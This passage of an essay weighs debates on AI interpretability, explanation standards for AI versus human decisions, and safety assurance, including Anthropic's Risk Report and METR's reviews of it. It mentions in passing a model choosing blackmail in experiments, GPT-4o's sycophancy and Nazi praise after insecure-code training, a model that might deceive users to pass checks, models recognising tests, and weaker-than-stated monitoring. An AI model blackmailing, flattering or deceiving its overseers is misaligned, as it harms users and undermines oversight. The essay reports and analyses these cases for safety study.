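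Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a check-up that reliably finds problems such as a tendency to deceive. Anthropic had already found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably with such tools by 2027.

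Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that a real MRI scan cannot trace a person's thoughts. But Amodei hopes for a diagnosis, which requires much less. The Virginia teacher's scans showed a removable cause without explaining any single decision he made. Amodei compares the plan to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and then scans again. The two sides disagree less about the aim than about whether features and circuits are the way to achieve it.

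Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to people who think complexity rules out explanation. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on explaining living things. That is a fair answer to anyone who concludes that networks can't be explained because brains are hard to explain. But the 6507 chip was also closed, deterministic and built by people, and the standard methods of neuroscience did not reveal how it worked. Complete access to a system is a large advantage, but researchers still have to find the right way to describe it.

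Potts is less confident about safety, where he says he has no success story. People noticed from GPT-4o's behaviour that it had become extremely sycophantic, and its developer fixed this by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits helped. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise.

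### Should AI meet a higher standard than people?

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that nobody expects this of people. An applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer within seconds. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but the brain process that weighted them remains hidden.

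People give practical reasons instead. Zerilli and colleagues describe these using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Their example is Mary, who stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. A list of her brain states would not help anyone wanting to know why she stayed in.

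They think an algorithm can offer something similar. A car insurer's system could show a driver which facts raised or lowered his predicted risk, and tell him that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on the stakes of a decision, not on who or what makes it. They accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

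Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument from two premises:

1. Decisions by opaque AI are no less transparent than decisions by people.
2. If that is true, critics are wrong to demand more transparency from opaque AI.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first premise. People who give a reason for a decision usually try to act on it afterwards, partly because others criticise them if they don't. A confabulated reason can therefore become a real one. Peters cites later versions of the choice-blindness experiment. People who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and many defended the opposite of their original view. The change in attitude lasted at least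 a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

Peters contrasts this with AI systems that rely on a separate program for their explanations. One such program, LIME, varies a model's inputs and fits a simpler model to the resulting changes in its outputs. Suppose a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explaining program gives age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation has no effect on the system, which will go on using ethnicity, whereas an official who gave age as the reason would be under some pressure to use age from then on.

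This difference is real, but it makes only a person's later decisions more transparent. If a recruiter turns Ruth down on a hunch and blames her lack of experience, Ruth has a false account of her rejection, even if the recruiter really does require experience from everyone after her. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions. The contrast is also weaker for language models, because what they write affects what they write next. In the blackmail experiments, a model's own ethical doubts could change its decision. But writing down a reason does not change the model's weights, so it normally has no influence on a new conversation.

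Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, raise a different problem for the first premise. They imagine an image-recognition network with 1,200 inputs, each a number for the colour of one pixel. Its decision about whether a picture contains a dog might depend on a combination such as

x<sub>1</sub><sup>7</sup> × (1/x<sub>2</sub><sup>3</sup>) × x<sub>4</sub> × ∛x<sub>5</sub>

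Günther and Kasirzadeh call a neural network a "proper black box" when nobody can translate its workings into beliefs, such as a belief about dogs. They argue that nobody can state such a network's reasons and that a simplified account might misrepresent them, so the network can be explained only by describing its design.

A network can stop being a proper black box as methods improve. Cammarata and others have found simple descriptions for many neurons that once looked meaningless, though critics doubt that these descriptions explain much. If a network is a proper black box, a description of its design would contain formulas like this one. An engineer might be able to use them, but someone refused a loan would learn nothing from them.

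Hill himself disputes the second premise. He thinks we can tolerate human opacity because the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from one person to the next, and fairly safe, whereas those inside AI systems change quickly and come from different data and goals. Some theorists fear that an AI might decide to turn the universe into paper clips, which no person will do, however opaque. Hill's more ordinary worry is that AI will invent forms of discrimination and ways to hide them.

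Although the killings by Whitman and Tamura show that human decisions are not always safe, Hill is right that people mostly fail in familiar ways. GPT-4o started praising Nazis after it was trained on insecure code, which nobody would expect of a careless programmer.

Similarity is not always an advantage, though. If 1,000 recruiters each have an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, about ten of them will have it. If copies of one model with the same 1% chance replace them all, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copy has the fault and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this without accepting a double standard. They answer the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people by pointing out that a supreme court's rulings do too. Wider impact means higher stakes, and they would apply the stricter standard to both.

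Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue against the second premise, using the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. Saying that the system wrongly "believed" the plane was going up and "decided" to push its nose down doesn't help anyone prevent another crash, because it leaves out the reliance on a single sensor. Human behaviour sometimes needs to be explained by design too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But they argue that we can explain the design of an algorithm more often than that of a brain, and change it more easily. They conclude that we are more responsible for what an algorithm does, and should hold it to a higher standard.

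The example supports explanations of design, but it doesn't show that anyone can provide them for a large neural network. Nobody chose a language model's weights the way engineers chose to rely on one sensor. The point about responsibility is stronger, because developers choose the training data. Anthropic's work on blackmail showed that better data could correct a model even though the company couldn't fully explain how.

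### Did explanation ever depend on internals?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the numbers pass through it. She still doesn't know whether she was refused for her low income, her late card payments or her habit of following fans of French film on Twitter.

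Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look inside the network, because what a score or a sentence means depends on outside facts, such as how people trained the system and what they use it for. They also point out that people have always explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about the computations in their brains, so explanation doesn't require such knowledge. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that this knowledge is also irrelevant, in which case studying a network's internal structure would never reveal its reasons. But they admit they have not given Lucie any procedure for getting a justification from the bank's system.

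They are right that people can often explain a decision without such knowledge, but that doesn't make the knowledge irrelevant. As Davidson argued, someone can have a reason for an act and perform it for a different reason. Lucie's income might be a good reason to refuse her, even though her taste in films actually lowered her score. To find out what lowered it, the bank needs evidence about causes. It can get some of this evidence without looking inside the network, for example by changing one entry in her application and running the network again. But looking inside can show that a plausible explanation is wrong, as it did when researchers traced how Haiku adds.

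In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematical geneticist Simon Myers turn a similar idea into a method. They propose that users treat an AI system as a conversation partner, asking for its reasons, asking what it would say if an assumption changed, comparing its answers to related questions and confronting it with contradictions. Chater and Myers accept that people often confabulate, but argue that we cope by testing one another's justifications instead of simply accepting them. They also note that we trust other people partly because we share their kind of mind and evolutionary history. This may be one reason a stranger's decision seems less opaque than a machine's.

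Their checks can expose careless or contradictory answers and can be used without a model's weights. But a false account can pass them. Haiku could say that it carries the one in every sum, answer follow-up questions consistently, and correctly work out what would happen if a digit changed, yet still be wrong about how it adds. Asking a model what it would have done without a hint is also a much weaker test than removing the hint and running the model again.

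Haiku did not need to deceive anyone for this to happen. Chater and Myers concede that a sufficiently capable system could pass all their checks and still be unreliable in important ways, possibly because it was trying to deceive users. They accept that understanding internal mechanisms is very important for safety. Amodei compares talking to a model to test it for deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

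### Reasons, repairs and assurance

Much of this disagreement arises because people want explanations for different purposes. Lucie wants a reason she can understand and challenge. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that "justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, matters most for fairness and for contesting a decision. The bank might tell Lucie that she made several late payments and that people with similar records often fail to repay, and she could then check both claims.

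However, a sound justification may not be the actual reason for the refusal. If the network lowered Lucie's score because of her ethnicity, she has a serious complaint even if her late payments would have justified the same decision. Someone must therefore check that the stated facts produced the result. Zerilli and colleagues' demand for equal standards is most convincing here, since a human loan officer owes Lucie the same honesty. The check is easier with a network, because the bank can submit her application twice with one detail changed, and the first submission will not affect the second result.

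To repair a system, an engineer needs to know what to change and whether the change worked. After the 737 Max crash, engineers needed to know about the sensor. But retraining largely repaired the misaligned GPT-4o without any explanation of what had gone wrong inside the model. Internal evidence helps with a repair if it points to a better one or shows that the fault has been hidden rather than fixed.

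Assurance against a rare disaster is much harder, because it means showing that something almost never happens. If a failure has probability p on each occasion, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a model fails at a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million actions, a company would need about three million tests without a failure. If its models then took ten million actions a week, a rate of one in a million would still mean ten failures a week. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

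Companies therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and tests of current models. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

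In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July 2026, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

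The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited doesn't need to explain how the model decides. Ruth's manager can leave her alone with a till that never holds more than £20, whatever her motives are. Once he gives her the key to the safe, he needs to know more about her. Zerilli and colleagues' rule that the standard should depend on the stakes would also require more evidence about AI as it becomes more capable, without applying a double standard.

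That may happen soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to assess the risk from models that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
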